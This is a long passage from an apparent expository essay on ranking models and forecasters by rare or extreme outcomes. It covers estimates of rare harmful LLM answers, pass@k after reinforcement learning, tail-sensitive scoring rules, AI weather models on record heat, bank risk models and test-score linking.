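The forecasts need test queries that resemble the ones users will send, but people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it. The forecasts also depend on only ten observations, so chance matters a good deal. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured risk by the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues' estimator avoids this last problem by covering any answer that the judge considers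 harmful. They used it to predict, from 30% of their reworded queries, the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. That was a fairly easy test, since the larger set was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one and both presumably contained rewordings of the same queries.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether their forecasts could predict which of two language models, used to write test queries, would find the riskiest query on a fixed budget. The more expensive model wrote better queries, but the cheaper one could write 10 to 100 times as many. Over 223 comparisons, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They were therefore often right about large differences in the extremes,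 but little better than guessing about small ones. This is only indirect evidence about safety rankings, because the models compared were writing the queries rather than being tested.

### Different behaviours, different prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) directly compares 12 models on two rare and costly malfunctions: writing at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, and repeating the same phrases almost endlessly. The prompts are random strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second, usually small, language model. They are unlike natural questions, but they give every model the same well-defined set of inputs.

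To reach rare responses, the researchers work in stages. They try 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 that produce the most extreme responses, and make small random changes to these to find 900 more that are at least as extreme. They then repeat this with the new set. With Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the first set produced at least 330 tokens, and a tenth of the second set at least 562. In the third set, 39.4% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%. In the four cases where the researchers could check their estimates by ordinary sampling, the two methods agreed.

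With prompts from one shared source, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the ten open models. Ranking the models by overlong responses and by repetition gives the same order for 40 of the 45 pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.78). Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a model that repeats itself endlessly also writes too much. But Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the model least likely to write an overlong response, is only fifth best on repetition, which accounts for four of the five reversed pairs. Someone who used the ranking for overlong responses to choose the model least prone to repetition would have passed over four better ones.

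The source of the prompts also matters, since changing it altered some probabilities almost 60-fold. When the researchers built each model's prompts from its own vocabulary, Nemotron-Nano-9B had the third-highest rate of overlong responses among eight models, but with shared prompts it had the second-lowest. The first ranking does not compare the models fairly, because each was given different prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled measurements, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. A ranking by rare behaviour always applies to a particular set of inputs, and these results suggest that the choice of inputs can matter more for such rankings than for average scores.

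### Rare successes

The same mathematics applies to rare abilities. The metric pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it follows the earlier formula with successes in place of failures. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. A model that always solves a few problems can score higher at k = 1, but lower at large k, than a model that solves each of many problems occasionally.

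Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the successful attempts are made more likely. The trained models were better at pass@1 in mathematics, programming and problems with images. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

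The results for individual problems show why. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero, so training had made the model more like A and less like B. On one competition, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the original could solve.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved on a school-level test. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain why the original model overtook the trained one on that test. The trained model's less varied answers don't seem to be the full explanation either. Making them more random helped slightly, but the original model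 stayed ahead when both were given many attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The usual training algorithm compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average score of a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight in their training experiments. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts would produce a success in only about 3% of such groups, so training rarely reinforces the solution, and the model may lose it while improving others.

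The curves do not always cross. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on six kinds of problem, including logic puzzles and questions about tables. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter model crossed at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the original throughout the range tested. Training also extended what both models could do on a logic puzzle that they had probably seldom met in their earlier training. Settings that control the randomness of the answers changed the results at large k, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution in using pass@k to define the limits of a model's ability.

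Cai and colleagues tried to prevent the crossing. They looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Their method raised pass@256 above the original model's in 14 of 15 comparisons (five models on three mathematics tests) and left it equal in the other, with an average gain of 9.8 points. Standard training lowered it by 0.5 points on average.

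The individual comparisons varied considerably around that average. Standard training raised pass@1 in nine of the 15. In those nine, pass@256 rose in five, stayed the same in one and fell in three, so a lead at one attempt became a deficit at 256 attempts a third of the time.

Cai and colleagues' results do not refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. The new method also uses worked solutions from a teacher model, though only a few. The test conditions may also have held the models back. One of the five, a DeepSeek reasoning model, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, which is surprisingly poor for a reasoning model. Some abilities were lost even with the new method. The original models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. Training made 226 of these solvable, but 350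 problems were unsolved afterwards, so 38 that the original models had solved must have become unsolved.

Pass@1 gives the right order for someone who will use a model's first answer. Someone who can check answers easily, such as by running a program's tests, may do better with the model that leads at large k. The order at large k may also be more useful to a safety team that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, since a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would look incapable in most single-attempt tests.

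### Ranking by the worst results

An evaluator who cares about rare failures can also choose a metric that gives them more weight. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, was an early proposal of this kind for language models. It borrows a measure from finance called tail value at risk, which is the average of the worst share p of a model's results. One model ranks above another if this average is at least as good for every p. At p = 1 the average covers every result, so the higher-ranked model must also have at least as good a mean. This condition is second-order stochastic dominance, a less demanding version of the dominance discussed earlier. Few real models satisfy even this condition exactly, so the paper ranks models by how close they come to it.

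They applied the method to 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic metrics into one score for each answer. They compared the result with mean win rate, a measure of how often a model beats its rivals that leaderboards often used at the time. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by every other method they tried. Mean win rate did not reveal Flan-T5's problem because it ignores how badly a model loses, so a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one both count as one loss.

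In a second test, on toxic language, five models kept the same overall order under either of two kinds of dominance. But the order depended on which text the toxicity detector scored. Falcon 40b ranked fourth when the detector scored only the model's own words, and second when it scored the prompt and reply together. Both tests concern only moderately rare results. With 5,000 instructions, the worst 1% is 50 answers, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers will probably not appear at all.

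Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate rare failures from the overall score. They define 12 metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

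One of their metrics measures the same kind of spread that separated models A and B. An evaluator runs an agent several times on each task, finds its success rate s on that task and averages (2s − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50% and would tie in a ranking by accuracy, but only the first lets users learn which tasks they can trust it with.

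Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out, reasoning that good results elsewhere could otherwise mask an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. Their safety score has a similar weakness because it is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits one of the lowest severity (0.25) on 4% of tasks. To distinguish these two agents, an evaluator has to use the study's separate metrics for the frequency and severity of violations.

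## Does the order of forecasts survive extreme conditions?

A forecaster can publish a single number for tomorrow's rain, or a probability for every possible amount. Meteorologists and economists rank probability forecasts with proper scoring rules, on which a lower score is usually better. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a rule S is proper if someone who believes that the outcome Y follows the distribution G cannot expect a better score by reporting any other distribution F:

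E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G

For a single event, the Brier score is a proper rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes a flood has a 30% chance and reports 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10% would raise the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

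The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a river equal chances of peaking at 2 metres and at 4 metres, and it peaks at 4. For every z between 2 and 4 metres, F(z) is 0.5 and 1{y ≤ z} is 0, so the score is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 metres. A forecaster who was certain of 3 metres scores 1 metre, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

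### A wrong tail with a nearly perfect score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate a forecast with the right tail from one with the wrong tail. The argument takes four steps:

1. Let G be the true distribution, and let F have a heavier tail, so that F overstates the probability of extreme values by a factor that grows without limit.
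2. Mix the two into a new forecast M, which consists of a small share λ of F and a share 1 − λ of G.
3. At high enough values, the share from F dominates M's tail, however small λ is. M therefore has the wrong tail.
4. M's expected score can exceed the true forecast's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, the expected loss from forecasting G when F is true. As λ shrinks, the difference in scores disappears.

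The last step follows from propriety alone, which requires M to score at least as well as G when outcomes follow M. Most of those outcomes come from G, so M cannot do much worse than G on the outcomes that come from G.

Suppose the rain from a storm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. Let F be a distribution with the same mean in which the probability of more than x mm is (1 + x/10)⁻², and let forecast M be the true distribution with 1% of F mixed in. The true chance of more than 200 mm is about 2 in a billion, but under M it is 1 in 44,000, which is 11,000 times too high. The true forecast has an expected CRPS of 5 mm, and M's is only 0.000026 mm worse. A forecast that has the right shape but overstates every amount by 1% is 0.00025 mm worse than the true forecast, nearly ten times M's loss, so the CRPS ranks it below M even though its probability of more than 200 mm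 is only 22% too high.

The opposite error, reporting G when M is true, is more dangerous but leads to the same small loss in CRPS. The forecaster then believes that a 200 mm storm is 11,000 times rarer than it is.

Using several proper scores does not solve the problem. For any finite set of them, we can choose a λ small enough to bring M close to a perfect score on all of them. They may then all rank M above a forecast with a better tail, and their agreement would only reflect a shared weakness. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to infinite collections of scores. If a collection always scored the truth better than every heavier-tailed forecast by a fixed margin, its penalties would have no upper limit when the heavier tail was the true one. We could use such a collection to tell whether a tail was right or wrong, but not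 to rank imperfect forecasts.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that this difficulty is not special to extremes. Mixing in a tiny share of another distribution can also change the variance by any amount while hardly affecting the score, and nobody gives up scoring ordinary forecasts for that reason. They argue that the real limit is the data, and that scores remain useful for forecasts of yearly maxima or of the amounts by which rain exceeds a high threshold. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves say that a high quantile, such as the daily rainfall exceeded on one day in a hundred, is easier to score than the shape of the tail.

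The objection seems right for thresholds that the data reach. In the storm example, though, if M were true, an evaluator would need about 44,000 storms to expect one above 200 mm.

### Judging forecasts by the disasters

Scoring forecasts only on the extreme events that happened does not solve the problem, and Lerch and colleagues use a simulation to show why. Each of its 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An informed forecaster knows the predictable part, while an uninformed one always issues the long-run distribution. An extremist knows as much as the informed forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

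| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranks last over all outcomes but first on the largest 5%. Absolute error and the logarithmic score, another proper rule, give the same two rankings. An evaluator who looked only at the extreme outcomes would therefore find that all four metrics gave first place to the forecaster who is worst overall.

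Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasts are scored only when a disaster happens, false alarms are not penalized, so the best strategy is always to forecast what would happen in a disaster, however unlikely one is. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the informed forecaster scores better even on extreme outcomes.

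The public often judges forecasters this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

Selecting cases by the forecasts can also go wrong. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines an agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems only when at least one forecasts 20 mm or more. If the second system's developers see the first system's forecast and think it is too low, they can forecast exactly 20 mm to make the case count, even if they expect less.

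### Scores that emphasise the extremes

Threshold-weighted scores avoid the dilemma by keeping every case and weighting the thresholds instead. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen value. A false alarm now counts against the forecaster, because the forecast gave too much probability to high values. In the simulation, with the weight on the largest 5% of values, the informed forecaster scores 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, which restores the right order.

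Weighted scores do not necessarily make good forecasters easier to identify. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests that used ordinary scores. Weighted scores are also proper scores, so Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem applies to them.

Taggart provides a similar remedy for single-number forecasts by splitting squared error at a threshold a into two parts that add up to the whole. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is:

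S₂(x, y) = (y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The upper part is zero when the forecast and the outcome are both below the threshold. A forecaster still does best on average by reporting the mean of their beliefs, so exaggerating does not help.

In Taggart's example with 10,000 artificial cases, two systems have nearly equal squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02. The first system has a much smaller error below a threshold of 10 (0.61 against 2.65), and the second has a much smaller error above it (1.36 against 3.53). A user who cares about high values should not treat these systems as tied.

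However, the upper part can penalize a false alarm more than a missed extreme. With a threshold of 35°C, the penalty is 1 if the forecast is 34°C and the temperature reaches 36°C, but 3 if the forecast is 36°C and the temperature reaches only 34°C. Someone responsible for protecting hospital patients from heat would probably want the larger penalty to fall on the missed extreme.

Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration, which means asking whether the forecast probabilities for extreme values can be trusted. The evaluator picks a high threshold and makes two checks:

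- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above the threshold should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it.
- **Severity:** when an outcome does exceed the threshold, the size of the excess should follow the distribution that the forecast implied.

In the formal definition, both have to hold as the threshold approaches the highest possible value.

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the same weather model's output in two ways, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which has a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was too light, so its forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable. The other version's tail was much more reliable, although it did not pass every statistical test at every threshold. An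 evaluator choosing by CRPS would have picked the wrong forecast for flood warnings.

A forecast can pass the check without being useful. Someone who issues the same long-run distribution every day can have perfect tail calibration without ever warning anyone of a particular storm. The evaluator also has to assess how well the forecasts distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

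AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models now often have lower average error, but Zhongwei Zhang and co-authors concluded in 2026 that they were worse than traditional models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Other researchers found AI models slightly better on extremes.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, reproduced this conflict with a single set of forecasts. They compared three AI models (Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather) with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything seen at that place in that month from 1979 to 2017.

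HRES generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind when measured only on records that occurred. But on Taggart's score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first. The table shows why, using rates pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed, per 100 that occurred | False alarms, per 100 that occurred |
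|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

The AI models forecast too few records because their developers train them to minimise the average squared error, which makes the mean of the possible outcomes the best forecast. If there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 32°C, the mean is 35°C, so the model will not show the dangerous temperature. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes show 42°C.

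Per 100 heat records, HRES misses 26 fewer than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. For someone who acts on the forecasts without adjusting them, HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. But a user could treat an Aurora forecast slightly below the record as a warning. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that most of the difference in scores comes from poor calibration. Correcting the forecasts first could therefore remove much of the apparent disagreement about which model is best.

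That supports the argument from agreement, and there is more direct evidence for it. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them. They found that the order of the models stayed largely the same as the threshold rose, even up to record-breaking events.

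Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoid comparing a mean with a single simulation. They tested two AI models that produce many possible forecasts, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against the European centre's ensemble of 50 physics simulations. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ensemble. All forecasts were for temperatures over land in 2022.

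| Forecast, three days ahead | Improvement in CRPS over the raw ensemble, all temperatures | Improvement in Brier score, record heat |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% |
| Corrected ensemble | 14% | 14% |

The forecasts rank in the same order on records as they do on average. The AI models' probabilities for record heat were close to right, whereas records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw ensemble predicted. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2.

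On this last measure, the corrected ensemble did as well as the AI models, at 9–16%. But only 0.72 records occurred for every one it predicted, so it caught many records partly by forecasting too many. Counting only misses rewards this overforecasting, which is the forecaster's dilemma.

The result depends partly on which temperatures the evaluator treats as true. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES as their main reference and compared them with ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. The HRES data contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their lead, and for forecasts valid at midnight UTC the raw ensemble had the better Brier score on records. The researchers then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and both AI models led again. The station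 data make the AI models' lead more convincing, although those data cover only heat in a single year.

Heat is also an easier case than a tropical cyclone, because temperature varies smoothly and there are many more observations. Biegert and colleagues review studies published between 2023 and 2026 in which AI models matched or beat physics models at predicting the paths of cyclones but often underestimated their strength. Newer models may not share this weakness. Still, an emergency planner who needs wind speeds cannot assume that the model that best predicts a cyclone's path also best predicts its winds.

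Two forecasts can have similar errors on many measures and still differ in how well they describe a storm. In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of 820 extreme events on 25 physical relationships, such as how wind, temperature and moisture vary together. For tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts were within 10% of each other on each of 15 standard error measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.51 points. This is one storm, chosen as an illustration, and a better physics score does not necessarily mean a better warning.

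### Risk models in calm and crisis

Banks forecast extreme losses. A common measure is value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed value at risk. Banks backtest their models by comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed.

*Marginals Versus Copulas* (2021) compares forecasts made from November 2004 to the end of 2018 by risk models that had passed a backtest. Before the financial crisis, the typical disagreement between models was 0.119% of the portfolio's value for value at risk and 0.063% for expected shortfall. In 2008 and 2009, it averaged 0.286%, more than twice either earlier figure. Nearly all of the most extreme disagreements about value at risk occurred in the last quarter of 2008. After the crisis, disagreement fell to 0.155% and 0.090%,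 still above pre-crisis levels.

A possible reason, which the paper takes from work by Jon Danielsson and colleagues, is that the models treat past data and sudden shocks differently. A model that weights several years of returns equally reacts slowly to a crash, while one that emphasises the last few weeks reacts at once. In a long calm period, both use similar data and give similar forecasts.

These figures probably overstate how much the models diverged, because they are shares of the portfolio's value. If every model doubled its forecast in a crisis, the gap between them would double too, even though their relative disagreement would be unchanged. Dividing the highest forecast by the lowest would remove this effect. The absolute gap still matters, however, to a bank that has to set aside money. The models had all passed their tests, but a risk manager who therefore treated them as interchangeable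 would have found that the choice between them mattered most in late 2008.

### The record that would settle it

To decide which forecaster to trust in extreme conditions, an evaluator needs forecasts that both forecasters stored in advance for every day, including quiet days. The evaluator should choose the threshold, and how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms, before seeing the results. The measurements should also come from a source that neither forecaster used for training. Wessel and colleagues used weather stations, which largely met this condition.

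The hardest requirement to meet is having enough independent extreme events. If a forecaster understates the chance of an extreme event by a factor of 1.48, as the raw ensemble did for record heat, an evaluator would need about 50 independent events for an 80% chance of detecting the error. For a once-a-century flood, collecting that many would take about 5,000 years of data from one river, or 50 years from 100 rivers that flood independently.

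Weather records contain fewer independent events than their size suggests. London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their 1979–2017 records on the same day in July 2022, in the same heatwave. Pooling many places also assumes that a forecaster is about equally good in all of them, but in Wessel and colleagues' study, WeatherGen's advantage on record heat was 21% globally and only 1–2% in Australia.

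A few more years of stored forecasts could plausibly settle the question for heat, but settling it for financial crises would take much longer. Losses exceed a correct 99% value at risk on about 25 trading days in a decade, and many of those days may fall in a single crisis. Until there have been many more crises, a bank has little basis for trusting one model over the others that passed the same backtest, and would be safer planning for the range of losses the models predict.

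## Does the decision need an order or a level?

A bank that sets money aside against losses needs to know how much to set aside, and ranking its risk models by how well they forecast does not provide that amount. The amount is a level, the value of a quantity rather than a place in an order. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, have dealt with this difference for decades because schools set pass marks and people often ask whether a score on one test can stand in for a score on another.

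### Interchangeable scores and matched scores

Most American colleges that use admission tests accept either the SAT or the ACT. *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores* (Dorans, 1999) distinguishes three ways of relating scores.

Equating makes scores interchangeable. It works for different editions of the SAT because the makers build them all to the same blueprint, so a student should get the same score on any of them, apart from measurement error. Concordance, which Dorans calls scaling, only matches scores that have the same percentile in some group. Among 103,525 students who took both the ACT and the SAT in the mid-1990s, a 30 in ACT mathematics matched a 680 in SAT mathematics. Prediction estimates a student's score on one test from the score on the other.

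Readers can easily mistake a concordance for a prediction. One concordance matches an ACT mathematics score of 15 with an SAT score of 360, but Dorans's averages and correlation imply that, because of regression to the mean, students with a 15 scored about 390 on the SAT on average. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* tells users to read matched scores as the same rank within a group and not to base decisions on a matched score alone.

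Equating also requires the two editions to be equally reliable. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) repeats a piece of testing lore that a weak candidate who can choose between two tests should take the less reliable one. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the candidate would average 40 on either test. The candidate has a 2% chance of passing if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a 16% chance if the standard deviation is 10 points.

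### How much one score reveals about the other

If we know nothing about a student, our uncertainty about the student's score is the standard deviation of everyone's scores. Once we know the student's score on a second test, with correlation r, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − r²) times as large. Dorans therefore measures the usefulness of the second score by the share of uncertainty it removes:

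reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

Removing half the uncertainty in predicting one test score from another requires a correlation of 0.866. Dorans treats this as the minimum for publishing a concordance, but acknowledges that any cutoff is arbitrary. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter, gives a second formula for people who use the concordance itself as a prediction. Their errors are larger, and the reduction is 1 − √(2(1 − r)), which reaches one half at a correlation of 0.875.

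| Correlation | Uncertainty removed by the best prediction | Uncertainty removed by a concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.866 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.92 | 61% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 86% |

Below 0.5, a concordance predicts worse than giving every student the average score.

Total scores on the ACT and SAT have a high correlation of 0.92. The SAT totals had a standard deviation of 194 points, so predicting a student's SAT total from their ACT score still leaves a standard error of about 76 points. To be right for 95% of students, a prediction has to allow about 150 points either way, on a scale from 400 to 1600.

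For jointly normal scores, a correlation of 0.866 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of two thirds, or 83% of pairs in the same order. Many pairs of AI metrics easily exceed that. The tau of 0.89 between the human and automatic rankings at TREC 2024 would remove 83% of the uncertainty about a run's score. But this holds only for an evaluator who already has scores on both metrics for a good sample of systems and can work out how to convert one metric's scores into the other's, because tau alone doesn't give the conversion.

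Dorans also doesn't rely on the correlation alone. The SAT total correlates at 0.87 with ACT English, just above the threshold, but half of the SAT total is mathematics. Few people would accept the total as a measure of English, so Dorans allows its use for prediction but not for concordance.

A correlation can be high even when two measurements of the same thing differ too much to be useful. Irizarry (2015), in *Correlation is not a measure of reproducibility*, gives the example of geneticists who repeat an experiment and correlate the two sets of gene activity readings. Suppose that, on a scale where each unit is a doubling, true activity has a standard deviation of 3 and the difference between repeats has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 1/√(1 + 1/9), or 0.95, though a gene's second reading is typically double or half the first. Spearman's rho has the same weakness, and neither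 coefficient changes if every reading in the second experiment is too high by the same amount. Irizarry recommends reporting the typical difference between the two readings, in the units of the measurement.

### Why a committee rejected a common scale

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested using statistics to make the existing tests comparable instead. Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could link the commercial and state tests to one another and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know.

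The committee concluded that linking the tests was not feasible. Its interim report, the National Research Council's *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998), explains that the tests differed in content, question type and difficulty, how and when schools gave them, and how people scored and used them. The final report adds that linking fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar.

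Earlier attempts to link test scores had worked better for groups than for individuals. A link between North Carolina's state test and NAEP predicted the statewide average with modest error. But when a 1998 study of four states linked individual pupils' scores, the 95% interval was almost two standard deviations wide. A pupil whose estimated NAEP score was average could have been anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile.

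Links between tests also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP, probably because teachers aligned their lessons with the state test, which carried rewards and penalties. A conversion table made before that change would overstate later pupils' NAEP scores. Developers who train on material resembling one benchmark can cause the same drift between AI benchmarks, even if the models' order doesn't change.

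The National Research Council committee saw some value in linking tests. In the 1970s, researchers had linked eight reading tests with reasonable accuracy, though the tests had changed by the time the results came out. In the summary of its report, the committee concluded more generally that a link between two tests can be acceptable for one purpose but not for another.

### Disagreement at the cut score

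The committee cites a 1997 study by Waltman of Iowa fourth-graders who had taken both NAEP and the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills. NAEP sorts pupils into basic, proficient and advanced levels. Waltman set pass marks on the Iowa test to match these levels in two ways, by having people apply NAEP's written descriptions of the levels and by using equal percentiles. The two tests classified at least two thirds of the pupils at the advanced level differently.

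Two problems can produce a figure like this, and one is a difference in level. The cut scores set on the Iowa test were more lenient than NAEP's, so more pupils reached each achievement level. If two tests ranked pupils identically but one called 6% of them advanced and the other called 2% advanced, they would still disagree about two thirds of the pupils the first test called advanced.

The other problem is imperfect correlation, which remains when both tests select the same number of people. ACT and SAT totals have a correlation of 0.92. Assuming the scores are jointly normal, we estimate that if a college admitted the top half of applicants on one test, 13% of those admitted would have missed the cut on the other. If it admitted the top tenth, the figure would be 28%. The overlap shrinks as the cut gets stricter, as it did with the two graders of harmful answers.

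Most applicants who make the top tenth on only one of the tests come close on the other. Only about 6% of the applicants in the top tenth on one test would fall outside the top fifth on the other. A college that wants a strong class will get one from either test. The choice of test matters more to an applicant just below the cutoff, or to a developer whose model can be used only if its failure rate stays under a set maximum.

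### The ends of the scale

A cut score near the top or bottom raises a further difficulty, because most tests measure very strong and very weak candidates least precisely. The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, shows why. It gives a person of ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty b correctly:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The information a question provides about a person's ability is P(1 − P). This is greatest when the person has an even chance, and close to zero when the question is far too easy or far too hard. Adding it up over all the questions gives the test information I(θ), and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√I(θ). Psychometricians call this a conditional standard error because it depends on the person's ability. For a test of 40 questions that all have difficulty 0:

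| Ability | Expected correct answers | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 1.19 |

The expected score rises by nine questions between abilities 0 and 1, and by about one between 3 and 4. The table is symmetrical, so the differences are the same below 0.

An evaluator who looks only at the number of correct answers may miss this, because that number varies less near the top. Its standard deviation is 3.2 questions at ability 0 and 0.8 at ability 4. Error bars on a nearly saturated benchmark are therefore short, even though the benchmark hardly distinguishes the models.

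A perfect score on a test gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. If a model answers all 40 questions correctly, its true failure rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Two models that both score 40 could therefore differ greatly in how often they fail.

In Dorans's data, 611 students scored the maximum of 800 in SAT mathematics and only 193 scored 790, which suggests that the scale's ceiling was too low to measure some students' full ability. The differences a ceiling hides can matter, because higher scores go with greater adult achievements even within the top 1% of students, according to the Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Gifted Education* (2018).

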